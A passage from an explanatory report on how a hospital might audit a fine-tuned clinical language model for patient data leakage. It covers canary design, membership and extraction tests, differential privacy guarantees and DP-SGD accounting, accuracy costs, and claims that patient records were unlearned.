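
Planting more canaries in a single run raises the ceiling and takes little extra work. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) examines whether an auditor could make the bound as reliable as they like by adding more. One obstacle is that canaries interfere with each other.

If two canaries are similar, training on one also makes the other more probable, so an unplanted canary can look planted. Once the model has learned from the first, adding the second also changes it less. Both effects make it harder to guess which canaries were planted. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, credit this theory to several earlier works, including *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025).

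For least-squares regression, a much simpler kind of model, Dagréou and colleagues worked out the effect exactly. Planting canary 1 changes the model's error on canary 2 by

$$\gamma\, x_1^{\top} K^{-1} x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two canaries' features, $K$ summarises the features of the real data, and $\gamma$ is a number that depends on the canaries and the fitted model. The expression is zero when the canaries are unrelated in the sense that $K$ defines. For neural networks, they used the same idea as an approximation and designed canaries whose internal representations overlap as little as possible.

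They tested 1,000 canaries on an image classifier and measured how many of the planted ones an attack could identify at a 5% false positive rate. When the canaries were ordinary images from the dataset, the attack found 5%, the same as guessing. It found 22% of images with deliberately wrong labels and 31% of the specially designed images, but only 11% of the designed images when the design method omitted the step that reduces overlap. An auditor who chose ordinary images would have reported no leakage from the same training process.

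Even with the designed canaries, results varied between runs. The average over 15 runs was 31%, but the lowest was 17%, so a hospital that ran the audit once could get an unusually low figure by chance.

Dagréou and colleagues tested only image models, and their method adjusts pixels gradually, which has no direct equivalent for words. The principle still applies to notes. If the hospital made 1,000 canaries from one template and changed only the record number, the canaries would probably interfere badly with one another. The hospital should also vary the names, wards, complaints and layout.

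### Which canaries a fine-tuned language model memorises

The study closest to the hospital's situation is *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, by Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, for one epoch on the Enron emails. They made 6,000 canaries of each type, planted 3,000 and held back the rest. They scored each canary by how much fine-tuning increased its log-probability.

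The types ranged from ordinary to bizarre:

- real Enron emails held out of the training data
- the openings of real emails, with endings written by a model
- a template filled with invented names, addresses and telephone numbers
- a pair of tokens that never occur together in the data, repeated 30 times
- 60 tokens chosen completely at random
- invented emails that Gemma wrote at different temperatures

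The temperature setting controls how often a model picks improbable tokens. At 0.8, Gemma's invented emails read like normal office messages. At 2.0, they began normally and then broke down into fragments, and at 3.0 they were almost entirely nonsense in several languages.

The high-temperature emails were the easiest to detect. In one test with ten copies of each canary, the attack separated planted from unplanted ones perfectly. Completely random tokens did worse unless each canary appeared 30 times. Mitchell and colleagues also tested extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checking whether it could produce the next ten. The more readable emails, with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5, leaked most in this test. Since membership and extraction tests work best with different canaries, a hospital that wants to make claims about both needs more than one type.

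Carlini and colleagues earlier recommended canaries very unlike the training data to approximate the worst case, and more typical ones for the average case. But with LoRA, a canary can be too strange for the model to memorise. In tests on a smaller Gemma model, canaries were easiest to detect when generated at a temperature of 0.8 to 1.0 for LoRA rank 4, 1.5 for rank 16 and 2.0 for rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the attack also detected random tokens perfectly. A vendor that used LoRA at a low rank and planted random strings could therefore get a reassuring result mainly because the canaries were too strange for the model to memorise.

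An audit with weak canaries can miss leakage even when the vendor adds noise to training, as DP requires. Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller model with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically worthless, and planted each canary once. They set the threshold for concerning leakage at the equivalent of finding 75% of planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of canaries that were not planted. Only Gemma's invented emails crossed it, so an audit with any of the older canary types would have missed the problem.

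The number of copies matters for the hospital because its real patients average 12 notes each. A canary planted as a single note gives little evidence of whether the model would leak a name that appears in all 12. The hospital could instead invent whole patients, each with 12 notes that repeat the same name, telephone number and history. Planting 500 such patients would add 6,000 notes, or 1% of the dataset. The Gemma experiments with ten copies replaced 6.4% of the training data, and many copies of the strangest canaries made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary emails.

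### Leakage through synthetic notes

The hospital might keep the model private and share only synthetic notes it writes. Vendors often present synthetic data as a way to avoid privacy problems, since none of the notes belong to a real patient. Mitchell and colleagues tested this claim by having each fine-tuned Gemma model write 100,000 emails and searching them for traces of the canaries.

An older attack counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the synthetic text and checks whether a canary contains many of the common pairs. Mitchell and colleagues instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails and measured which canaries became more probable. Even a canary that never appears in the synthetic text can slightly shift word choice across thousands of emails, and the new model accumulates those shifts. The table shows the share of planted canaries that each attack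 identified at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would identify 1%.

| Canary type | Token pairs, 10 copies | Fresh model, 10 copies | Fresh model, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented emails, temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Invented emails, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Real openings, generated endings | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Held-out real emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | Not tested |
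| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | Not tested |

The older attack barely beat guessing on any of these canaries, so an audit that relied on it would have passed all the synthetic datasets. The row for held-out real emails is the most relevant to patients, because those canaries are real examples of the sensitive data. With ten copies of each, the new attack found about one in eight of them without access to the model trained on them. It could also complete some canaries.

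Sharing only synthetic data still gave substantial protection. The same canaries were much easier to detect with the fine-tuned model, and with three copies of each canary, most of the signal in the synthetic data disappeared. The experiments used only one amount of synthetic text, so they do not show how the risk would change if the hospital released more. For the example hospital, synthetic notes look considerably safer than model weights, but they would need a separate audit. Patients with long, repetitive charts would probably be the most exposed.

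### Random labels on real patients

A hospital can attach an invented detail to each real patient's record instead of inventing whole patients. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, researchers at Imperial College London added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training. Nothing else in the record predicts the label, so a model can consistently favour the right one only if it has memorised each patient's label.

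If $\pi_i$ is the probability the model gives to patient $i$'s true label when choosing between the two, the patient's score is

$$2\pi_i - 1$$

A score of 1 means the model assigns all probability to the right label, −1 means it assigns all probability to the wrong one, and 0 means it favors neither. The model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients' coded records scored an average of 0.969 for those patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others.

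The average score for the other patients was near zero because the model, though often very confident about them, was wrong as often as it was right. A high score for one patient is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, since an unmemorised patient has about an even chance of a positive score. To account for this, the researchers count the patients with strongly positive scores and subtract the number with equally strong negative ones. As a share of all patients, the difference was 92.5% in the training data and −0.1% outside it.

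This count can estimate how many patients the model has memorised, but not which ones. A longer label, such as a random six-digit code, would help identify them. A model that had memorised nothing would rank the true code first for about one patient in a million, so a first-place ranking would be strong evidence that the model had memorised that patient. The hospital would have to check that adding such codes did not make the model less useful.

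Random labels have an advantage over invented patients because the hospital doesn't need to assume that a canary resembles a real chart. But a model could recall a label without revealing a diagnosis. The overtrained model could also reconstruct its training records, but nearly all the label scores were at the maximum, so the researchers could not determine whether patients with higher scores were easier to reconstruct. The method is promising, but it has had only one successful check, and nobody has yet reported using it on a normally trained model, so a low score would be hard to interpret.

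### From canaries to patients

Mitchell and colleagues say that a low result from an empirical privacy audit is necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private, and they encourage developers to also use formal methods such as differential privacy. That seems right, most clearly for canaries.

Canaries that resemble typical patients, like average scores, can fail to reveal leakage of the most exposed patients' records. If 50 of the hospital's 50,000 patients are highly exposed, and the hospital plants 500 invented patients resembling a random selection of real ones, there is about a 61% chance that none will be as exposed as those 50. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* re-examined five privacy defences and concluded that earlier tests had underestimated leakage by a factor of about ten, partly because they failed to measure it for the most vulnerable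 examples and partly because they used weak attacks.

An auditor can design canaries to stand in for the most exposed patients. If the model does not reveal even those, ordinary patients should be safer. Newer methods have made this more practical. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) optimized images to be as detectable as possible, which more than doubled the measured lower bound on ε in some settings. Canaries designed on a small model also worked on larger ones, so an auditor need not repeat the design work for every model. Dagréou and colleagues then cut the time to design canaries for one dataset from around four days to just over an hour. For language models, Mitchell and colleagues generated canaries using only a prompt and a higher temperature.

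This reply is reason enough to reject audits that use only random strings or only typical notes. But a canary that is easier to detect than other canaries may still be harder to detect than some real patients. The hospital can look for such patients by measuring how much fine-tuning raised the probability of each real note and comparing the increases with those for its canaries. If the probability of some patients' notes rose more than that of any canary, the canaries probably don't cover the worst case. Taking the same measurement on notes from patients held out of training would show how much of the increase comes from learning the hospital's general style.

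Canary tests can also overstate the risk. A canary full of broken sentences, planted ten times in the training data, may leak when no patient's chart would. A vendor with a bad result could fairly point this out, but would then need evidence from more realistic canaries, such as the held-out real emails in the Gemma study.

Canaries also test only for the kinds of leak the hospital designs them to detect. A random record number tests whether the model retains strings, but the result is weak evidence of whether it would disclose a diagnosis in different words. To test for that, the hospital could give each invented patient one of eight sensitive diagnoses at random, keep the rest of the chart consistent with all eight, and later ask the model which one the patient has. A model that had learned nothing about these patients would be right about one time in eight.

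Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in a separate test model, trained with exactly the same settings as the final one. This keeps invented patients out of the released model, but it relies on both models memorising alike, and Szep and colleagues' results for German names varied widely between runs of the same training recipe. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the released model, which also avoids training a second one. This is the better approach for an attestation about particular weights. The hospital should then make sure that the invented notes contain no false medical lessons, such as a dangerous dose presented as routine.

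If the hospital plants canaries in the released model, the partner can repeat the test on the weights it receives. The invented records are nobody's private information, so the hospital can give the partner the full list. The partner cannot repeat extraction audits or membership tests in this way, because they require real notes.

The partner would still have to trust that the hospital planted the canaries. If a careless or dishonest vendor left them out of the training data, the test would find no difference between the two groups, and the model would appear private. As a safeguard, an outside auditor could randomly choose which canaries to plant and watch the training run. Another safeguard is to plant a few canaries hundreds of times, so that any working test should detect them. If the partner can't detect those, it should reject the result.

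## Differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one patient's data can change the result of training. This limit holds against every attack on the finished model, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas audits and canary tests cover only the attacks somebody tried. The limit comes from a proof about the training procedure, so the hospital has to build DP into training from the start. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the limit, what counts as one patient's data, and whether the code matches the proof.

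### The definition

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that $D'$ lacks one patient. Training involves chance, so each dataset can lead to many different models. A training procedure $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

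For example, $S$ could be all the models from which a certain attack produces a certain patient's diagnosis. If the model is trained without the patient's notes, the attack might still get the diagnosis by luck one time in a thousand. With the notes, at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, it can succeed at most about 2.7 times in a thousand, since $e$ is about 2.7. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) compares the real world with one in which the person lives off the grid and nobody knows they exist. Any harm must be about as likely in one as in the other. Near and Darais wrote the guidelines for NIST, the US standards agency, which published the final version, SP 800-226, with more precise wording in March 2025.

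The δ term allows for rare failures, which can expose a patient's entire record. Near and Darais point out that a program that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes all their data can satisfy the definition if δ is greater than $1/n$. At δ = 0.00001, a common choice, a program could also qualify by publishing each of the hospital's 50,000 charts with a probability of 0.00001, which would expose at least one patient about 39% of the time. The usual way of training models with DP does not fail like this, but a partner that sees only ε and δ cannot tell whether the hospital used it. The hospital should choose a δ well below 1 in 50,000 and describe its training method.

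Differential privacy has a property called post-processing, which test results lack. Unless the partner also has the notes, nothing it does with the weights can weaken the guarantee. The same ε and δ apply even if it sends the model a million prompts, fine-tunes it again or has it write synthetic notes.

Further training on the same notes weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. If the hospital retrains on the same patients every quarter at ε = 1 and shares each version, the year's four releases have a combined ε of up to 4. Trial runs also add to the total if the hospital uses their results to choose the final model's settings.

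### Training with DP-SGD

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient for each batch of text, which is a list of adjustments to the weights that would make the text more probable. DP-SGD limits and blurs each patient's effect on those adjustments. Suppose the hospital wants to protect whole patients:

1. At each step, the software includes each of the 50,000 patients with a probability of 1%, so a batch contains about 500 patients.
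2. It calculates a separate gradient for each patient's notes. If the gradient's overall size exceeds a fixed limit $C$, the software scales it down to $C$. This is called clipping, and it stops a patient with a very unusual chart from having an outsized effect.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, divides by 500 and adjusts the weights.
4. It repeats this for the planned number of steps, and an accounting program works out the total ε and δ.

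If $g_i$ is patient $i$'s gradient and $B$ is the batch, the adjustment at each step follows

$$\frac{1}{500}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \text{clip}(g_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where σ sets the amount of noise. At σ = 1, the noise in any one direction is typically about as large as the most that one patient can contribute. If hundreds of patients' notes all push the model towards "metformin" after "type 2 diabetes", their combined effect is far larger than the noise. One patient's telephone number has no such support.

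Much of the protection comes from choosing patients at random for each step. Three passes over the data take about 300 steps. If every patient took part in every step at σ = 1, the total ε would be over 200, which offers no meaningful protection. With random selection, each patient takes part in only about three steps, and an attacker does not know which. Rényi DP, a standard accounting method, then gives a total ε of about 1.8 at δ = 0.000001.

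### Turning epsilon into risk

An expert who has to judge whether a risk is "very small" needs more than a value of ε, and the definition of differential privacy implies several limits that are easier to interpret. If δ is negligible, a membership attack's true positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate. An attacker's odds that a patient was in the training data can also rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1, for example, a suspicion of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) can rise to at most 2.7%.

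Similar reasoning covers extraction and attribute inference. Let κ be an attacker's chance of guessing a secret correctly from a model trained without the patient. With the patient's data included, the chance is at most

$$\min\left(e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\ 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)\right)$$

The table gives these limits for two kinds of secret, a random six-digit number and a diagnosis equally likely to be any of eight.

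| ε | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives | Highest level a 1% suspicion of membership can reach | Chance of guessing the six-digit number | Chance of guessing the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3 in a million | 34% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 7 in a million | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% | 55 in a million | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 12 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 16% | Over 99.99% |

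At ε = 8, the guarantee barely limits what an attacker can infer about membership or diagnoses, but it still makes an attacker very unlikely to recover a random number in one guess. A hospital could therefore have good evidence that its model won't reveal record numbers but almost none that it won't reveal who has HIV. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies such limits to the 2020 US census, calls it a mistake to think DP offers only one coarse guarantee summed up in a single number.

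These limits also give the hospital a figure that no extraction audit could provide. At ε = 1.8 and δ = 0.000001, an attacker who guessed once at each patient's six-digit number would average at most 0.35 correct guesses across all 50,000 patients, compared with 0.05 by chance.

For models trained with DP-SGD, though, the limits in the table are often far too pessimistic. Mitchell and colleagues prefer a different measure, Gaussian DP, because it often describes modern training methods more accurately. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling $M(D)$ from $M(D')$ is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The limit on a membership attack becomes

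$$\text{true positive rate} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{false positive rate}) + \mu\right)$$

where Φ again converts a position on the standard normal curve into a probability.

A procedure with μ = 1.67 has an ε of about 8 at δ = 0.00001. The ε guarantee alone could let an attack find nearly every member at a 1% false positive rate, while the μ guarantee limits the attack to at most about 25% of members. The curve for this μ also limits the chance of guessing the diagnosis to about 70%, where the table allows 99.97%. These limits are still poor protection, but they do provide some. A partner that receives only "ε = 8" cannot tell which limit applies, so a hospital that can prove a value of μ should report it.

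### One note or one patient

All these figures assume that $D$ and $D'$ differ by all of one patient's records. DP software usually protects a single training example, which here would be one note. Near and Darais consider the choice of what to protect, called the unit of privacy, more important in many ways than ε.

A patient with 12 notes can affect training 12 times over. If δ is zero, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note allows up to ε = 12 for that patient, and the bottom row of the table shows how little that rules out. If δ is not zero, the result is even worse, because δ grows by a factor of

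$$\frac{e^{12} - 1}{e - 1} \approx 94{,}700$$

A δ of 0.00001 per note then becomes about 0.95 per patient, which permits almost any leak. This is an upper bound, and the model may leak far less, but the hospital could not prove that from the note-level figures. Twelve notes per patient is also only the average, and the patients with the longest charts, who are often the sickest, get the weakest guarantee.

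Near and Darais use taxi records to illustrate the problem. Protecting each trip separately doesn't hide where someone lives if they take a taxi home every night. Similarly, note-level DP can hide whether a patient came in on a particular Tuesday without hiding a diagnosis that appears in every one of their notes.

The hospital can fix this by clipping each patient's combined gradient, as in the steps above, or by capping the number of notes per patient. A cap of five would turn a note-level guarantee into a patient-level one, but the hospital would need more noise to reach the same ε and would have to leave some notes out of training.

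The word "differ" also needs a definition. Some guarantees compare datasets with and without one patient's data, while others compare datasets in which one patient's data has been swapped for different data. A swap is one removal and one addition, so it can double ε. This matters when the attacker already knows that someone was a patient and wants to know whether they have HIV. Under a with-or-without guarantee of ε = 1, the attacker's suspicion of HIV could rise from 1% to 6.9% (the limit for ε = 2) rather than 2.7% (the limit for ε = 1).

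Even a patient-level guarantee normally covers only the patient's own chart. A mother's notes may mention her son's schizophrenia, and a transplant recipient's notes may name the donor. Brown, Lee and colleagues raised this problem in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). If three relatives' charts mention the son's illness, it remains in the training data even after his own chart is removed. DP still limits what the model reveals about the illness, but only with the weaker guarantee that applies to a group of four patients, the son and his three relatives. The hospital is unlikely to know how many charts mention each person.

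### What the guarantee leaves out

DP does not stop a model from learning facts about people in general, since that is the purpose of training. If the notes show that most people who take a certain drug have HIV, anyone who knows that a patient takes the drug can infer that the patient probably has HIV. Removing that patient from the data would hardly change the pattern. Near and Darais state that DP does not prevent people from making inferences about an individual. A hospital that promises its partner "nobody can use this model to infer a patient's diagnosis" would be promising more than DP can guarantee.

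The guarantee also covers only the data used in the DP training. The hospital starts from an open-weight model that a company trained on a very large web dataset, probably without DP. If a patient has written about their illness on a public forum, the original model may already have memorised the post. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini question the practice of treating such web data as harmless in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022). The hospital could fairly reply that it did not cause that leak, but the patient may not care which stage of training exposed their diagnosis.

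Other releases can also undo the protection. If the hospital has already shared a version of the model trained on the same notes without DP, the new guarantee does not make that version safer. DP also does not protect the original notes, and Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data would completely nullify the guarantee.

### Privacy and accuracy on clinical text

The noise that protects patients also makes it harder for the model to learn. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) measured this effect on a task close to everyday hospital work, assigning diagnosis codes to intensive-care discharge summaries. They fine-tuned models with a billion weights on 44,778 notes. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of assigned codes that were right with the share of right codes that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

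| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA | – | – | – | 0.52 |
| DP-SGD on the real notes | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 | – |
| Training on synthetic notes from a DP model | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 | – |
| Learning from two larger DP models | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 | – |

At ε = 2, DP reduced the score by at least half. In the last method, one larger model wrote synthetic notes, another labelled them, and the small model learned from the labelled notes. The small model inherits the larger models' privacy guarantee because training on their outputs counts as post-processing. But the two larger models had to share the total ε, which probably explains why the method did worse than plain DP-SGD at ε = 2. It also took 38 to 49 hours of training, compared with 3 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

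Dufour and Duncan also ran a membership attack, which had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.51 against the DP models and 0.565 against the model without DP. The AUC did not change systematically with ε, and they suggest that within this range the presence of noise matters more than the exact value of ε. A simpler explanation is that the attack was too weak to detect a difference between ε = 2 and ε = 6, since it used no reference models and barely worked even without DP.

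Differential privacy reduced performance less for a medical chatbot. *PrivMedChat* (2026) measures perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it from 37.3 to 20.0, while the DP versions reached between 24.3 and 25.3, keeping roughly 70% to 75% of the improvement. This is probably because a chatbot can rely more on what it learned in pre-training, while diagnosis coding depends more on the notes.

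The example hospital should expect a real loss of accuracy, especially at ε = 1 or below. It has 13 times as many notes as Dufour and Duncan had, and more data usually reduces the effect of the noise. But for a patient-level guarantee, the number of patients matters most, and the hospital's 50,000 patients are not many more than Dufour and Duncan's 44,778 notes.

The loss is also uneven. The DP models in *PrivMedChat* leaned towards the most common answer, and those in Dufour and Duncan's study generally did worse on rarer diagnoses. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, told NIST's news service that small groups stand out more and may need extra noise. A DP model therefore learns least about patients with rare conditions, whom Knolle and colleagues' audit found to be among the most exposed.

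### Identifiers that reappear despite DP

A critic of DP might cite Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 clinical notes, whose real identifiers had been replaced with realistic substitutes. Then they gave each model key phrases from a note, with identifiers removed, and asked it to write a new one. They counted the notes for which the model's version contained an identifier from the original:

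| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 27 | 32 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 13 | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 20 | 28 | 49 |

These figures are averages over three runs, with about 100 key phrases from each of two extraction programs. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that DP fine-tuning alone does not prevent leaks and that the synthetic notes do not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard.

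The results do not show that DP failed. For Llama 3.1, the count was almost the same with and without DP, which suggests that most of its matches did not come from memorising the notes. In one example, the prompt said that the patient "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". The original note said "Alaska Air", but a model that had never seen the note might make the same guess. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that pre-training explains much of the leakage, but they did not count matches for a model without fine-tuning or for notes held out of training, so they cannot separate guesses from leaks. GPT-2's count fell from 49 to 15 at ε = 1, as one would expect if DP had removed most of what that model had memorised.

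The study is more useful as a warning about prompts. Leaving identifiers in the key phrases raised the count for Llama 3.1 at ε = 1 from 27 to 293. DP protects the notes used in training, but not text that a user pastes into the prompt. A hospital that generates synthetic notes this way also needs to clean the prompts, and should check the output before sharing it.

The guarantee in this study is also weaker than a reader might assume from ε = 1. It covers single notes, and δ is 1/1,304, about the level at which a program could publish one whole note and still satisfy the guarantee.

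DP has been more effective at preventing models from reproducing random strings, as expected from the six-digit column of the risk table. Sarkar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers planted canaries in Yelp reviews. A model trained without DP reproduced four of the five canaries, while one trained at ε = 4 reproduced none, even though some canaries appeared 100 times. They also cite VaultGemma, a Google model trained with DP, which showed no detectable memorisation when testers prompted it with 50 tokens from its training documents and checked whether it produced the next 50.

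How much a model leaks in practice can also depend on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the pre-training data. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) as finding that LoRA protects fine-tuning data better when the two differ. Because two models with the same ε can leak different amounts, this is a reason to test the hospital's own model, but it does not justify claiming a smaller ε.

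### Faulty code and shuffled batches

A proof about DP-SGD applies only to code that implements DP-SGD correctly. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited an open-source implementation of a DP training method. The measured lower bound on ε exceeded the value its developers claimed, so the implementation almost certainly did not provide the claimed guarantee.

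Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Suppose a programmer clips the average gradient of each batch instead of each patient's own gradient. One patient could then shift the clipped average by as much as $2C$, which is 1,000 times the maximum shift of $C/500$ that the noise was chosen to hide. Training would still run normally, and the model would probably look better than a correctly trained one. Near and Darais advise developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own DP code.

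A subtler fault lies in how the software picks each batch. The accounting for the hospital's example assumes that every patient has an independent 1% chance of taking part in each step. Over 300 steps, about 5% of patients would never take part, and others would take part five or six times. Ordinary training software instead shuffles the data and goes through it batch by batch, so every patient takes part exactly once per pass.

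Training on shuffled batches removes some of the uncertainty that the proof relies on. With three shuffled passes at σ = 1, the hospital can prove only about ε = 9 without relying on the random order, not 1.8. The true value may be lower, because an attacker still does not know which batch contained the patient. But a hospital that trained this way and reported ε = 1.8 would be attesting to a guarantee it had not proved. The partner could not detect this from the weights, so it should ask how the software drew the batches.

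### What a complete claim states

"We trained the model with differential privacy" says almost nothing, and adding a value of ε does not help much. Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top and everything it depends on underneath. Applied to the hospital, their advice suggests that an attestation should state:

- ε and δ, with the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, so that others can repeat the calculation
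- the unit of privacy, any cap on notes per patient, and whether the guarantee concerns removing or swapping a patient's data
- which software the hospital used, and how it drew the batches
- any other models, statistics or datasets that the hospital has released from the same notes
- who could see the notes during training, and how the hospital secures them now

A vendor can report a smaller ε without changing the model, for example by choosing a larger δ. In an example from Near and Darais, the same training procedure has ε = 1.45 at δ = 0.01 and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. A reader who compared only the 1.45 with another vendor's ε = 3 could choose the less private model.

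Nobody has settled how small ε needs to be. According to Near and Darais, the current consensus is that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations have used values of up to 20, and experiments show that the higher values do not always protect people. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 deployments described in papers or blog posts. *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such cases in a public database. A hospital could then compare its choices with those of similar organisations, although common practice is not proof of safety.

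### How DP compares with the European test

Differential privacy makes nearly the same comparison as the EDPB's draft No Inference test, which checks a model trained on $D$ against one trained on $D'$. With differential privacy, one proof covers all 50,000 patients and requires no extra training runs.

The EDPB specifies that $D'$ must contain no data relating to the person. For the son with schizophrenia, that means deleting both his own chart and the sentence about him in his mother's notes. In patient-level DP, $D'$ omits only his chart, so the hospital could satisfy DP at a small ε and still fail the EDPB's test because of that sentence.

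DP and the EDPB's test also differ in how much change they allow. DP lets the two models differ by an amount that ε controls, while the EDPB asks whether an inference works in the same way with both. A footnote in the guidelines allows some difference, since its criterion is a significantly different belief "on which an action could turn". At ε = 1, a 1% suspicion that someone was in the training data can rise to 2.7%, which would rarely change what anyone does. But a 30% suspicion can rise to 54%, and an insurer might well act on that. The hospital would therefore need to consider both ε and what attackers are likely to believe already.

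A model can also pass the European test without a DP guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset and every possible attacker, while the EDPB considers the actual notes and the means someone is reasonably likely to use. An ordinary fine-tuned model may reveal nothing about the hospital's patients, but the hospital would then have to rely on tests to show this.

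## Claims that records were unlearned

A hospital may need to remove patient records from a model it has already trained. Patients may withdraw consent or request erasure under the GDPR, the hospital may discover that it never had permission to use certain notes, or an audit may find that the model has memorised a note. Deleting the notes from the hospital's servers does not change the model. The hospital may claim that the model has "unlearned" the records, meaning that it now behaves as if they had never been in the training data. The reliability of that claim depends mostly on how the hospital removed them.

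### Retraining without the records

Suppose 20 of the hospital's 50,000 patients withdraw. The most reliable response is to go back to the original public model and fine-tune it again on the notes of the other 49,980. This is called exact unlearning, because the hospital trained the new model without the 20 patients' notes.

Cost is the usual objection to retraining, but it seems much less of an obstacle for a fine-tuned model. The public model never saw the hospital's notes, so the hospital only has to repeat the fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb used earlier to cost a membership audit, three epochs on all 1.6 billion tokens would take about 160 GPU hours, or $800 at $5 an hour. Checking the new model's accuracy and repeating the privacy audits would probably cost more than the computing. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an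 estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, which rules out starting again for each request. *REMEDI* (Sharma and Chunchu, 2026), a set of unlearning tests built on intensive-care records, calls exact unlearning of patient data intractable, which seems too pessimistic when only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

Retraining is more of a burden when patients withdraw often. A scheme called SISA reduces the work by splitting the training data into separate shards, training one model on each, and combining the models' predictions. If a patient withdraws, the hospital retrains only the model trained on that patient's notes.

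With 20 shards of 2,500 patients, one withdrawal would require about 8 GPU hours instead of 160. But 20 patients who withdraw together will rarely share a shard. The expected number of shards that contain at least one of them is

$$20 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 12.8$$

so the hospital would have to retrain about 13 of its 20 models. It would also have to run all 20 whenever a doctor asked a question, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the patients. Hayes and colleagues warn that such schemes need enough data to train an accurate model on every shard. Smaller datasets also tend to increase memorisation, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found, so sharding could make leaks about the remaining patients more likely. For the example hospital, collecting withdrawals and retraining once a month or once a quarter looks simpler, if the law allows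 the delay.

### Adjusting the finished weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and tries to undo the effect of the removed records. One common method, GradDiff, reverses ordinary training for the patients who withdrew and continues it for everyone else. Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *AMNESIA*, write its objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}(D_f, w) + \mathcal{L}(D_r, w)$$

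where $w$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ is the forget set (the 20 patients' notes) and $D_r$ is the retain set (everyone else's). The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the notes a high probability. In their version, the software works as follows:

1. It freezes every weight except those in one layer of the model, to limit damage to everything else the model has learned.
2. It takes a batch of notes from the forget set and another from the retain set, and calculates the loss on each.
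3. It adjusts the unfrozen weights to make the forget notes less probable and the retain notes more probable.
4. It repeats this for a fixed number of passes, three in their experiments, and stops.

It is hard to know when to stop GradDiff, because it keeps lowering the probability of the patients' notes with no built-in target. A model that never saw the notes would still give most of their sentences a fairly high probability, because they resemble other patients' notes. Traces of the notes remain if the hospital stops too early, but if it stops too late, the model gives the notes an unusually low probability, which an attacker can use to recognise the 20 patients.

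### Matching a retrained model

Researchers usually judge unlearning by whether anyone could distinguish the resulting model from one retrained without the records. Because training involves chance, they compare the distributions of models that the two processes could produce, not two sets of weights. In exact unlearning, the two distributions are identical.

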